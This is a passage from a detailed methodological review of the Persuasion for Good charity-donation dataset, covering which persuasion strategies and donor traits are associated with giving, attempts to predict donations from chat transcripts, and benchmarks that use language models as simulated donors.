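Even without a control group, researchers can check whether certain arguments, or certain kinds of persuadee, appear more often in conversations that ended in a donation. Wang and colleagues did this in 2019 with their ten persuasion strategies, and Petrova and colleagues did it in 2026 with 41. In both studies, the persuader's choice of arguments poorly predicted whether the persuadee gave.

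### The ten strategies

Wang and colleagues analysed the 252 different persuadees in the annotated subset using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with several factors at once. The outcome was whether the persuadee gave anything, because the amounts were too skewed to be useful. The regression gives each strategy a coefficient. A positive coefficient means that donations were more common where persuaders used the strategy more, and zero means no link.

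Only donation information, the practical details of how to give and where the money goes, had a statistically significant coefficient (0.31, p < 0.05). If there were no real link, chance would produce one this strong less than one time in 20. Each extra unit of donation information went with 36% higher odds of a gift (e^0.31 ≈ 1.36). For someone with a 54% chance of giving, that would mean a chance of about 62%.

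Logical appeals (0.06), emotional appeals (0.03) and credibility appeals (-0.11) had lower coefficients than donation information. Persuaders used credibility appeals most often. Personal stories had a higher coefficient than donation information, at 0.36, but it was not significant, probably because persuaders told so few of them. We therefore can't conclude that donation information works better than personal stories.

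Even the one positive result is shaky. If none of the ten strategies were linked to giving, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 - 0.95¹⁰), and Wang and colleagues did not correct for this. They also point out that people who already intended to donate were more likely to ask how to do it. In their sample conversation, for example, the persuadee asks whether the money comes out of their reward, and the coders label the persuader's answer as donation information.

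*RESPER* (2021), which labelled how persuadees resisted, complicates this explanation because it found that persuadees who asked more questions refused more often. But those questions include suspicious ones about where the money goes, and someone who asks that is in a different frame of mind from someone who asks how to pay.

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) also found the link with donation information in a later analysis of the same 300 conversations, *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*. The coefficient was 0.25 (p = 0.013) after controlling for the persuadee's age and four psychological traits. However, their donation figures are odd. They count 73.3% of persuadees as donors and report an average gift of $39.74, or about $11,900 across 300 conversations. That is more than five times the total implied by Petrova and colleagues' average for all 1,017 conversations. The 73.3%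 is closer to the share who agreed to donate during the chat than to the share who donated, so the results may partly reflect promises rather than donations.

### The people who gave

Wang and colleagues could use the whole dataset to study the persuadees' backgrounds, since this didn't require labelled sentences. Five characteristics were significantly linked with giving.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | p-value |
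|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.58 | below 0.001 |
| Weight given to care for others | 0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Rational decision style | 0.25 | below 0.05 |
| Weight given to benevolence | 0.18 | below 0.05 |
| Age, per year | 0.02 | below 0.05 |

The coefficient for age is small because it applies to a single year. A 20-year difference in age adds up to 0.4, enough to raise a 54% chance of giving to about 64%.

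Wang and colleagues list 37 coefficients for demographic and psychological characteristics, so we would expect about two to look significant by chance. Agreeableness and care remain significant after correcting for this, but one or two of the other three significant results could easily be due to chance. People who took part more than once also seem to be counted more than once, which would make the p-values somewhat too low.

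Some of Wang and colleagues' explanations go beyond their results. They suggest that older people gave more because they may have more money and children of their own. The coefficient for income in the same table is -0.01, which doesn't support the point about money, though income is not the same as savings. They also write that intuitive decision makers were less likely to donate, but that coefficient is -0.02 and far from statistically significant.

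These links have one advantage over the links with strategies, because persuadees answered the personality questions before the chat and nothing the persuader wrote could have changed their answers. But the links describe who gives, not who can be persuaded. Agreeable people might have given just as much to a donation box, with no conversation. If so, a charity that aimed its persuaders at agreeable people would receive many donations, but the persuaders would have caused few of them.

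Agreeable people also seemed a little more likely to keep the promises they made in the chat. The result was not statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues warn against concluding much from it.

### Do different people respond to different arguments?

Tailored arguments can work better than generic ones only if a strategy's effect depends on who hears it, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, if emotional appeals make extroverts more likely to give and introverts less likely, they might have no effect on average but still be very useful to a model that can tell the two apart.

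Wang and colleagues found no significant link between emotional appeals and giving overall, but the link was more positive among more extroverted persuadees (coefficient 0.54). Personal questions, such as whether someone has children, were associated with more giving among more neurotic persuadees (0.76) and less giving among those who put more weight on authority (-0.97).

The appendix tables cover five personality traits, six moral foundations and two decision styles, each combined with ten strategies, which makes 130 interactions. At the 5% threshold, six or seven would look significant on average even if no strategy worked better on one kind of person than another. The tables mark 11 as significant. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce 11 or more about 6% of the time. The true figure is higher because the tests overlap, since they use the same 252 people and related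 traits.

A few of the 11 could still be real, but there is no way to tell which. None has a p-value below 0.01, although one or two of 130 tests should by chance alone. A standard correction for 130 tests would require a p-value below 0.0004. Some of the results are also hard to believe. The interaction between agreeableness and being asked whether one has heard of Save the Children has a coefficient of -1.34, which would mean that this harmless question greatly reduces giving among agreeable people, who are otherwise the most likely to give.

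The sample was far too small to show whether different kinds of people respond differently to a strategy, which statisticians call an interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the figure in its title. With evenly balanced groups, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the estimate of an average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, which is a reasonable guess, it is four times harder to distinguish from noise. Chance error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so making up for this takes 16 times as many people. Detecting a strategy that raises giving by 12 points on average would take about 540 people. By this reasoning, detecting a 6-point difference in how two kinds of people respond to it would take more than 8,000.

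Wang and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the interactions until all the conversations are labeled. But they also say the evidence supports the existence of such differences, and they suggest that a machine could ask more open people whether they know the charity. The coefficient behind that suggestion (1.40) is large but not significant. Shi and colleagues later read the data as showing no significant interaction, which is the safer interpretation.

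Newer evidence on whether tailoring helps is mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals personalised to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. A language model that misjudges someone may therefore do better with a generic appeal.

### Labelling every conversation with language models

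The 2019 analysis of strategies left out more than two thirds of the conversations because nobody had labelled them. Petrova and colleagues had three publicly downloadable language models label all 10,600 of the persuaders' messages. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3:30b, Mistral AI's Mistral-Small-3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Each model received each message with up to five earlier ones for context, chose one of 11 broad categories and then chose a strategy within it. There were 41 strategies, plus nine labels for greetings and other routine messages.

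All three models chose the same label for only 34.1% of messages, and the same category for 47.5%. Agreement between pairs of models on the exact strategy ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 on Cohen's kappa. An expert accepted 84 of the 100 labels they reviewed, but agreeing is easier when a model has already given an answer. The main results use Qwen's labels, with the other two models as a check.

Petrova and colleagues first tested whether conversations containing each category ended in a donation more or less often than those without it. None of the 11 categories showed a significant difference after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The test was not very sensitive, because a typical conversation used four or five strategies and some categories appeared in most conversations. Appeals to norms, morality or values, for example, occurred in 72% of conversations,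 which left few without them for comparison.

Of the 22 individual strategies that appeared in at least 20 conversations, guilt induction was the only one that went with significantly less giving. Of the 104 conversations that contained it, 32.7% ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of the other 913. In one example, a persuader says that children are dying of hunger every minute and asks, "Don't you want to help stop that?"

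The average gift was also lower in conversations that used guilt, at $0.67 against $2.34, but the impossible $700 entry makes that comparison unreliable. Those conversations raised only about $70 in total, so the entry must be in the other group, where it raises the average by 77 cents.

People donated more often when the persuader used reciprocity, which means offering something in exchange. Donations followed 72.2% of the 72 conversations that contained it and 52.2% of the rest. The result for a third strategy, commitment and consistency, which appeals to what people have already said or done, was borderline. Donations followed 63.5% of conversations with it and 51.2% of those without. The paper describes this difference as not significant after the Bonferroni correction, but reports a corrected p-value of 0.049, just under the threshold.

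The result for guilt hardly changed when Petrova and colleagues used the other models' labels. The gap was 23.0 points with Mistral's labels and 23.9 with Phi-4's, although Mistral labelled only 35 conversations as using guilt and Phi-4 36, and just 16 conversations got that label from all three models. This is good evidence that the gap doesn't depend on how one model labels guilt. But the same people made the same donations each time, so it isn't an independent replication. The gap for reciprocity was less stable, falling from 20.1 points to 10.4 with Phi-4's labels and 5.8 with Mistral's.

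The results also depend on how researchers define the categories. Petrova and colleagues found that reciprocity was the most successful strategy, and their example of it is, "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself." The 2019 scheme counts such an offer as self-modelling, which had almost no association with giving (a coefficient of -0.02).

### How much the arguments explain

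Petrova and colleagues also had Qwen rate each of the persuadees' messages for sentiment, from -1 (negative) to +1 (positive), and for interest in donating, from 0 to 2. Average sentiment was 0.44 among people who gave and 0.27 among people who didn't. Average interest was 1.24 among those who gave and 1.09 among those who didn't.

Among donors, neither rating was strongly related to the amount given. The ordinary correlation was 0.03 for sentiment and zero for interest. A few very large entries can distort that measure, so the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the gifts, is more informative here. It was weak but statistically significant for sentiment (0.11) and not significant for interest (0.06).

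The comparison between the persuader's arguments and the persuadee's reactions uses two measures of how well a regression separates donors from non-donors. For example, suppose 200 people are asked to donate and 100 do. A regression sorts them into two groups of 100, giving everyone in the first group a 57% chance of donating and everyone in the second a 43% chance. These predictions are exactly right, as 57 people in the first group and 43 in the second donate.

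The AUC is the chance that the regression ranks a randomly chosen donor above a randomly chosen non-donor, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the donor is in the higher group and the non-donor in the lower one 32.5% of the time (0.57 × 0.57). They are tied in the same group 49% of the time, and adding half of that, 24.5%, gives an AUC of 0.57.

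Pseudo R-squared measures how much better the regression does than giving everyone the same chance. For each person, take the probability that the regression gave to what that person actually did, take its natural logarithm, and add up the results to get the log-likelihood. Then

pseudo R² = 1 - (log-likelihood of the regression) / (log-likelihood with the same chance for everyone)

Pseudo R-squared is 0 for a useless regression and 1 for one that is always certain and always right. If each of the 200 people in the example gets a 50% chance, the log-likelihood is 200 × ln(0.5), or -138.6. The regression gave a probability of 0.57 to what 114 people did and 0.43 to what the other 86 did, so its log-likelihood is -136.7 and its pseudo R-squared is 0.014.

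Petrova and colleagues' regression on the strategy categories did about as well as this invented one, with a pseudo R-squared of 0.015 and an AUC of 0.58. Adding sentiment and interest raised the pseudo R-squared to 0.082. A smaller regression with only guilt, reciprocity, sentiment and interest had a pseudo R-squared of 0.080 and an AUC of 0.67. We would get roughly the same AUC by sorting people into two equal groups, where two thirds of one group and one third of the other donate.

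So the persuadee's reactions were much more informative about who gave than the persuader's arguments were. This is partly circular, because the ratings cover everything the persuadee wrote, including the message in which they agreed or refused to donate, and someone who agrees will score well for interest. It is more surprising that the ratings did not predict donations better. One reason is probably that many people agreed in the chat and then gave nothing.

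### When refusal causes the argument

The guilt result seems to show that guilt puts people off. Petrova and colleagues connect it to reactance, the theory that people resist when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose. Persuadees' replies to guilt were also unusually cold. Their average sentiment was 0.02, compared with 0.37 after persuasive messages in general, and 27% of the replies were negative.

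But reluctance to donate could instead have led persuaders to use guilt. Suppose a persuadee says in the sixth message that money is tight and she gives only to her local food bank. The persuader has already described the charity's work and offered to match her donation. With four turns left to fill, he asks how she can ignore starving children. She donates nothing, as she was going to do anyway. In another conversation, the persuadee agrees to donate in the third message, so the persuader has no reason to try guilt. If many conversations went like these, guilt appeals would be associated with fewer donations even if they had no effect on anyone.

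The timing of the guilt suggests that persuaders often turned to it when the persuadee already seemed reluctant to give. When guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 45.9% of persuadees gave, compared with 34.3% when it first appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it first appeared late, by which time the persuader would usually know that things were going badly. In conversations without guilt, 56.0% gave, and only the late group differed significantly from that figure. The early group contained only 37 people, so the margin of error on its figure is about 16 points either way.

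The same problem affects reciprocity in the opposite direction. The sample message begins with "That's great!", so the persuader was evidently replying to good news, and it is most natural to offer to match a donation after someone has agreed to make one. The same problem may also explain why calls to action were associated with less giving once the regression included sentiment and interest, since persuaders have to keep asking people who haven't said yes.

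Petrova and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but note that guilt was still associated with 40% lower odds of a donation after they adjusted for sentiment and interest. But a crude average of someone's mood over the whole conversation can't capture what the persuader knew when choosing the next message. And if guilt makes people less likely to donate by worsening their mood, adjusting for mood removes part of the effect that the regression is supposed to measure.

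Researchers could solve this by randomly assigning persuaders, before each chat, either to use guilt or to avoid it. They would then compare the two full groups, including the conversations in which persuaders ignored the instruction. Reluctant persuadees would be about equally common in both groups. Detecting a drop from 56% to 46% would take about 390 conversations in each group. The experiment would show whether guilt works better or worse than other arguments, but it would need a third group with no persuader to show whether either kind of conversation raises donations.

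Random assignment is easier with machines because they follow instructions about how to persuade more consistently than online workers do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied the persuader's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about charity. The changes affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

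## Can a donation be predicted from the conversation?

Petrova and colleagues' regression, which reached an AUC of 0.67, reduced each conversation to four numbers and so ignored most of what people wrote. A program that reads every word might predict donations much better. Several groups have tried to build one since 2020, but their programs have been far better at recognising a promise to donate than at predicting whether someone would donate.

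### The task and the score to beat

A program that predicts donations could be given the whole transcript, just the first few turns, or the transcript plus the persuadee's personality scores. The whole transcript usually includes the persuadee's answer, so the program can predict a donation just by recognising a statement such as "I will donate $1". A program given only the first five turns has to make its prediction without that statement.

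Researchers could try to predict whether the persuadee agreed to donate in the chat, whether they then gave anything, or how much they gave. A high score on predicting agreement is weak evidence that a model can predict giving, because more than a third of the people who agreed gave nothing.

Predictions of whether someone donated need to be more than 54% accurate to beat a program that ignores the conversation and always answers "gave", since 545 of the 1,017 persuadees donated. Some studies instead report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers. Always answering "gave" gets a macro F1 of only 0.35, but random guesses that match the actual proportions of donors and non-donors get about 0.50, so 0.50 is the score to beat.

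For amounts, the usual measure is

R² = 1 - (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and always guessing the average donation has an R² of 0. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

### Predicting what people said

The 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues, subtitled "the Baselines and Negative Results", reports scores only for labelling sentences. Part of the program also guessed whether the persuadee agreed to donate, to help the rest of the program learn, but the paper gives no score for those guesses.

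Chen and colleagues added a component to their labelling programs that learns which labels tend to follow which, but it didn't help, probably because persuasive conversations have no fixed order. The programs were also worse at labelling persuadees' sentences (a macro F1 of 52.5% at best) than persuaders', and they did poorly on people who refused early and agreed much later. When one persuadee wrote, "I would like to donate $0", and explained that they did believe in the cause, one program labelled this as a negative reaction instead of a refusal.

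Dutt, Joshi and Rosé (2020), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, tried to predict agreement from politeness, using the idea of "face", the public image people want others to respect. Asking for money threatens the persuadee's face because it imposes on them, while praising their kindness raises it. Two of the researchers labelled the sentences in 296 conversations according to whose face each one raised or attacked. The team then trained a neural network that predicted these labels and the outcome together and updated its estimate of the outcome after every sentence.

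The program's macro F1 for the outcome was 0.67. Of the 296 persuadees, 231 (78%) had agreed to donate. A program that correctly identified 32 of the 65 who had not agreed, and mislabelled 33 of those who had, would get about the same macro F1. It would be right 78% of the time, no more often than a program that always answered "agreed". Dutt and colleagues also seem to have chosen some of the program's settings by what worked best on the test conversations, which would inflate the score. When they trained the program on outcomes alone, without the face labels, it did no better than chance.

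One published conversation, in which the persuadee never agreed to donate, shows how erratic the program's estimates were. The estimated chance of success jumped from 34% to 79% when the persuadee asked if the persuader lived in the United States. It fell to 45% when the persuadee said they didn't wish to donate, then rose to 80% when they added that they preferred other charities.

*RESPER*, by a larger team that included all three of these researchers, used labels for how persuadees resisted, such as questioning the charity or saying they couldn't afford to give. The program received only the sequence of labels from each of 530 conversations. Its predictions had a macro F1 of 0.59 using the persuader's strategies, 0.62 using the persuadee's resistance and 0.65 using both. The label most strongly linked with refusal was "self-assertion", which means refusing outright, as in "Not today".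 Receiving that label is close to being told the outcome, but fewer than 1% of persuadees' sentences had it, and 82% contained no resistance. The paper defines failure as the persuadee refusing to donate but doesn't specify whether that means in the chat or in the donation box, so we can't be confident which of the two the program was predicting.

By 2022, Sanders and colleagues had trained a version of RoBERTa to tell from the persuadee's messages whether they had stated an intention to donate. It was right 90% of the time, which was better than always answering "agreed", since about 79% of persuadees in the annotated subset agreed to donate. However, its input included the messages in which people announced their decisions, so it was recognising agreement rather than predicting it.

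### Predicting what people gave

Sanders and colleagues' main system estimates, after each message, how well the conversation is going. They fitted a straight line to each conversation's estimates and checked whether the lines rose more steeply in conversations that turned out better. The correlation was 0.57 for their best program, so the slope accounted for about a third of the variation in outcomes (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

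However, the program was predicting their acceptability score, which combines the donation with personality traits and the sentiment of the conversation. Sentiment comes from the transcript, so the program was partly predicting a property of the text it was given. The researchers had also dropped the broken promises, which are the hardest cases to predict. The 0.57 therefore doesn't show that a third of the variation in donations is predictable.

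The system was weaker at judging individual messages. Three people rated every sentence in 12 conversations as moving towards a donation, away from one or neither. The system's estimates correlated with the running totals of these ratings at 0.37 to 0.59, but changes in its estimates from one message to the next correlated with the corresponding changes in the ratings at only 0.21 to 0.29. A fundraising bot would need accurate estimates of these changes to identify which messages helped.

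Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, set a stricter test by cutting each conversation off at a random point before the end and asking language models for the probability of an outcome. One of the eight tasks was to predict whether a donation occurs in Persuasion for Good. Others included predicting whether an argument between Wikipedia editors would end in a personal attack and whether a petitioner would win in court.

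They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not). Forecasting a 54% chance of donating for every persuadee would give a Brier score of about 0.249. The skill score is the percentage by which a forecaster reduces this error.

OpenAI's GPT-4 had an average skill score of 8.5% across the eight tasks after the researchers told it how often each outcome usually occurred and used about 250 past conversations to correct its probabilities. Without the correction, its score was 3.8%. If donations were typical of the eight tasks, a score of 8.5% would be like sorting persuadees into two equal groups, in which 68% and 39% donate. Predicting that everyone in the first group donates and no one in the second does would be right about 65% of the time. That is better than the 54% from predicting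 that everyone donates, but far below the 90% for recognising an announcement.

GPT-4 also underestimated the chance of unpleasant outcomes, such as personal attacks and refusals to donate, by about 11 percentage points on average. Sicilia and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on human ratings, since raters presumably dislike text about conflict.

In January 2026, Labruna and colleagues published the most direct attempt to predict the recorded amount. They hid the persuadees' messages so that the models couldn't read the answer there, though a persuader's thanks for a generous donation can still reveal it. They first asked two models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's o3, to guess the amount in dollars. The instructions gave the range in the data, $0 to $700, but also said that people usually gave around $2. The guesses were wrong by $61 to $68 on average, more than 30 times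 what most persuadees were probably paid. Removing the range from the instructions reduced the average error to $16–$18.

Labruna and colleagues' own method did much better. A language model rated the persuader's messages from 1 to 10 on six persuasion strategies, such as distraction and attacks on someone's reputation, and a small neural network learned to predict the donation in dollars from the ratings. This reduced the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) to $4.63, from about $100 with the better instructions. The paper correctly says that the method strongly outperforms the baselines, but its R² was -0.19, which implies that always guessing the average donation would have had a smaller typical error of about $4.24.

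The six strategies probably didn't help predict donations. They come from research on propaganda in the news, and one of them, attacking someone's reputation, is of little use when asking strangers to help children.

Zeng and colleagues asked how much people would have given if the persuader had replied differently. One program estimated the persuadee's Big Five traits from the chat, and another generated the persuadee's likely reactions to alternative replies. A third, trained on the real conversations and donations, estimated how much each altered conversation would raise. Choosing the most promising replies increased the estimated total from $477.62 to $506.82, or 6%. Without the personality estimates, the same approach reduced the estimated total by $24.60.

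No real person gave any of the extra $29.20, and the paper doesn't report how accurate the program that estimated it was. This is a serious omission because the method searches for the replies with the highest estimates, so it will tend to pick those that the program overrates. The altered conversations were also lists of numbers representing messages, and Zeng and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether such a conversation, put into words, would contain a donation.

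The personality estimates are also hard to trust. They had an R² of 0.39 when based on four turns of conversation but 0.32 when based on eight, and Zeng and colleagues chose a single turn as the most accurate. Reading more of what someone wrote should normally make their personality easier to judge. The opposite pattern could appear if parts of the same conversation were in both the training and test data, because the program could then learn to recognise particular people.

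| Work | Input | Target | Conversations | Best result | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutt and colleagues | Whole transcript | Agreed in the chat | 296, tested in five parts | Macro F1 of 0.67 | 0.50 |
| *RESPER* | Strategy labels for both people | Refused (in the chat or the record) | 530, tested in five parts | Macro F1 of 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Persuadee's messages | Stated an intention to give | Tested on the annotated subset | 90% correct | About 79% |
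| Sanders and colleagues | Transcript up to each message | Donation mixed with sentiment and traits | 577 for training, 174 for testing | Correlation of 0.57 | 0 |
| Sicilia and colleagues | Transcript cut off at a random point | Whether a donation occurs | One of eight datasets | Average skill score of 8.5% | 0% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Whole transcript | Amount given, up to $20 | 997, with 80% for training | No accuracy reported | |
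| Labruna and colleagues | Persuader's messages | Amount given | 711 for training, 153 for tuning, 153 for testing | R² of -0.19 | 0 |

None of these studies tried to predict the recorded donation from both the transcript and the persuadee's questionnaire scores, though that is the most obvious combination. Sanders and colleagues had the scores but included them in what they were predicting.

### Why donations are hard to predict

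A likely reason is that much of what decides a donation never appears in the transcript. A persuadee may have just had a large bill or already give to other charities, and not mention it. In *RESPER*, the persuadee's behaviour was more informative than the persuader's, and Wang and colleagues found that agreeable people gave more often. Both findings suggest that the person matters more than the argument, but none of these studies measured how much of the variation in donations is due to the person. Some people took part more than once, so researchers could start by checking how consistently the same persuadee gave.

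Some people who don't want to donate say yes out of politeness. In the annotated subset, 236 of the 300 persuadees agreed to donate, but 88 of them gave nothing. A program that recognised every agreement and always predicted a donation from it would be right about the other 148. Even if it were also right about all 64 people who didn't agree, its accuracy would be only 71%, or 66% using the higher rate of broken promises that Wang and colleagues report (43%). To do better, a program would have to distinguish sincere promises from insincere ones, and people who say yes to get out of an awkward conversation have a reason to sound sincere.

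A persuadee can refuse repeatedly and still agree to donate. Sanders and colleagues print a conversation in which the persuadee says "No thank you" three times and argues that small change won't help those children. The persuader keeps asking, and the persuadee finally writes, "If it makes you happy, go ahead and take .50". A program using only the first 16 messages would have predicted a refusal.

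Predicting amounts is harder still because a few entries are far larger than the rest. Suppose a program guesses $1 for everyone and is wrong by exactly $1 for 1,016 of the 1,017 persuadees. Their squared errors add up to 1,016. The remaining persuadee is recorded as giving $700, which alone adds 699², or 488,601. The program's score on this measure depends almost entirely on that one entry, which is probably a typing mistake. The entry can't have been among the 153 test conversations in the January 2026 study, because the errors there are far too small. If it was among the 711 used for training, it raised their average by almost a dollar, which could have pushed up the predictions for everyone else.

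The dataset is also small for both training and testing. Sanders and colleagues had 519 conversations left for training after setting some aside, and their larger RoBERTa models have about 355 million adjustable parameters. With 153 test conversations, the margin of error on a program's accuracy is about 8 percentage points, so a program that scored 60% could not be distinguished from one that always answered "gave".

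Finally, the decision itself may be partly random, depending on things like a persuadee's mood or whether a child interrupts them. Suppose half of persuadees have a 75% chance of giving and the other half a 33% chance. A program that knew everyone's exact chance would still be right only 71% of the time. Nobody knows how random these decisions were, so the best possible score is unknown. Sicilia and colleagues point out that they had no human forecasters for comparison. It would be useful to know whether an experienced fundraiser who read the first half of these chats could beat 65%.

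### Were the models too weak?

The poor results might instead mean that the programs were bad at interpreting text, as the early ones clearly were. Dutt and colleagues' program had the whole conversation, including the persuadee's answer, and still missed many of the refusals. Two years later, a better-trained program recognised stated intentions with 90% accuracy.

The strongest model in these studies, o3, dates from April 2025, and much better ones have come out since. It was given only the persuader's half of the conversation and had to predict a dollar amount, which is harder than predicting whether someone gave. GPT-4 was given both sides, but its published score is an average over eight very different tasks. So these studies don't show how well a strong model can predict whether someone gave when it has the full transcript.

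However, some evidence suggests that weak models don't explain the poor donation predictions. Labruna and colleagues also asked Gemma and o3 to predict how strongly readers would agree with a claim after reading an argument for it. o3 did much better on that task, with an R² of about 0.72, while Gemma's was slightly below zero. On donations, o3's average error was only about $2 smaller than Gemma's, and both did far worse than guessing the average. The main difference between the tasks is probably that for the ratings, the models were given each reader's initial agreement with the claim, which a stronger model can use better. For the donations, they were given nothing about the persuadee's starting point, and a stronger model can't make up for that missing information.

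Training on conversations with known outcomes also mattered more than model size in tests by Sicilia and colleagues. A small version of Meta's Llama-2 trained this way had about 11% less error on new conversations of the same kinds than a version ten times its size without that training.

A current model given whole transcripts would probably beat 54% easily, since believing what the persuadee says is enough to reach about 70%. A score close to 90% would be more surprising. The experiment would be cheap to run, but a very high score would need checking, because the dataset has been public since 2019 and the donations might have been in the model's training data.

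### Why a good predictor would not show that persuasion works

How well a program can predict donations doesn't tell us how many donations the conversation caused, or vice versa. Suppose 54% of people would give to Save the Children with or without a conversation, and they all say in the chat that they love the charity, while no one else does. A program could predict every donation perfectly, even though the persuaders had no effect. If instead the conversation raises everyone's chance of giving from 30% to 54%, the persuaders are very effective, but no program can do better than always answering "gave", because everyone has the same chance.

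Sicilia and colleagues acknowledge that their own work has a related limit, since they have no clear way to separate causation from correlation. A model can forecast accurately by picking up on something that merely accompanies the outcome. This does no harm if the aim is only to forecast, as when a charity wants to know how much money to expect.

Donation forecasts become a problem when a bot uses them to decide what to write. In one of the conversations that Zeng and colleagues reprint, the persuader thanks the persuadee for a generous donation near the end. Messages like this predict a donation very well because people write them after the other person has agreed. A bot that chose its messages by predicted donations might therefore thank people for their generosity in its first message. It would also avoid guilt appeals, even if persuaders had mostly used them on people who were already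 refusing.

A fundraiser would benefit more from predicting how much a conversation would change each person's chance of giving. Ten minutes of persuasion isn't worthwhile for someone with a 95% chance either way, but it might be for someone whose chance would rise from 20% to 40%. A program needs data from people randomly assigned to a conversation or to none to learn to predict this change, and Persuasion for Good doesn't have that data.

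## Tests with simulated donors and imaginary money

To avoid recruiting and paying human participants, researchers have turned Persuasion for Good into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. One model plays the persuader, and another plays the potential donor, with a written personality and an imaginary $2 to keep or give to Save the Children. The persuader's score is the average donation or the share of conversations that end in a donation. *METRO* (2026), which extracts strategies for machine persuaders from the 1,017 human conversations, describes testing on simulated people as common practice.

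### How a model plays the donor

*Strength Lies in Differences!* (2024) prints the instructions for its simulated persuadee. The model must stick to its persona, pretend to know little about Save the Children, and start out with little willingness to donate. Its willingness then depends on the persona and on how much the persuader influences it, and it should donate if convinced. The instructions also list possible responses, such as attacking the charity's credibility or arguing that helping is someone else's responsibility. *UP-NRPA* (2026) still uses these instructions.

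This simulated persuadee is instructed to donate once convinced, which settles part of the result in advance. A real persuadee can be convinced that Save the Children does good work and still keep the $2.

*Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) stays closer to the original participants by taking details such as age from the 2019 data. But it assigns each simulated donor an initial intention to donate, and a model rates that intention after every turn. The result is an estimate of stated intention, which is a poor guide to what real people give.

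Researchers have sometimes checked whether simulated persuadees sound human. For *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue* (2025), three people judged 50 pairs of conversations, some with a real person and some with a simulator. They labelled 48% "human" and 32% "simulator", and couldn't tell for the other 20%. This test doesn't measure whether the donations are realistic, since a model could write like an online worker but donate twice as often.

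### Nearly everyone gives

*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, from November 2026, uses the benchmark to test whether models persuade better when they converse through their tool interface, which they normally use to search the web or run code. The persuader calls a tool that sends a message, and the persuadee's reply comes back as the tool's result. Private reasoning from earlier turns also stays available to the persuader, whereas the ordinary chat set-up discards it.

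Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash played the persuaders, and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna played the persuadee, using 200 personas from *METRO*. There were ten personas for each combination of personality and decision style, which the persuaders couldn't see. Each persuader talked to each persona three times in each set-up, making 3,600 conversations. The last column below is the average gift divided by the share who gave.

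| Persuader | Set-up | Average gift (of $2) | Share who gave | Average among givers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Chat without reasoning | $0.63 | 85.2% | $0.74 |
| Qwen | Chat with reasoning | $0.68 | 95.3% | $0.71 |
| Qwen | Tool interface | $0.76 | 96.7% | $0.79 |
| DeepSeek | Chat without reasoning | $0.66 | 93.2% | $0.71 |
| DeepSeek | Chat with reasoning | $0.67 | 93.0% | $0.72 |
| DeepSeek | Tool interface | $0.69 | 93.2% | $0.74 |

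In 2019, 54% of the real persuadees gave, probably about 65 cents each. The simulated persuadees who gave donated a similar amount, 71 to 79 cents, so the two groups differed mainly in the share who gave.

This could be partly because current models are probably more persuasive than online workers following a list of tips. Within the simulation, changing the persuader or the set-up changed the share of simulated donors who gave by up to 12 percentage points, but even in the least successful version, 85% gave.

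The personas may also be more generous than the 2019 workers. *METRO*'s personas cover every combination of personality and decision style equally, and real online workers are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The simulated persuadee also loses nothing by donating the imaginary $2.

Models may be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on customer-service tasks. It found that the simulated users were "excessively cooperative" and showed too little realistic frustration, which made the systems they tested look more successful than they were with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several earlier studies with similar conclusions.

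The scoring also differs in a way that favours the machines. Each simulated conversation ends at the first valid donation decision, after an average of two or three messages from the persuader, whereas the real persuadees could agree in the chat and then privately decide not to give. The simulated donations are arguably better compared with the 79% who agreed in the chat than with the 54% who gave, and using the 79% figure removes more than half of the gap.

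The study can't separate these explanations because it varied only the persuader and the set-up. It gives better evidence on why the tool interface raised more money. Qwen's ordinary reasoning version mentioned a sum below $1 in an opening message to 88 of the personas, while the tool version never did. The tool version raised an average of $0.78 from these personas, compared with $0.57 for the ordinary version. With the 96 personas where neither version opened with a small sum, the tool version averaged $0.78 and the ordinary version $0.79. Most of the tool version's advantage therefore seems to come from not suggesting a small donation.

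This comparison is less confounded than those between strategies in the human conversations. The persuader wrote its opening message before it knew anything about the persuadee, so a reluctant persuadee can't have caused the low request. But the result only shows how GPT-6-Luna responds to small requests. A person might haggle, or give nothing because the larger request seemed greedy.

### Scoring a persuader without a persuadee

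Song and Wang (2024), in *Would You Like to Make a Donation?*, used no persuadee, human or simulated. One part of their system chose a persuasion strategy and another, based on OpenAI's small GPT-2 model from 2019, wrote the message. They argued that such a system was needed because ChatGPT still had shortcomings as a persuader.

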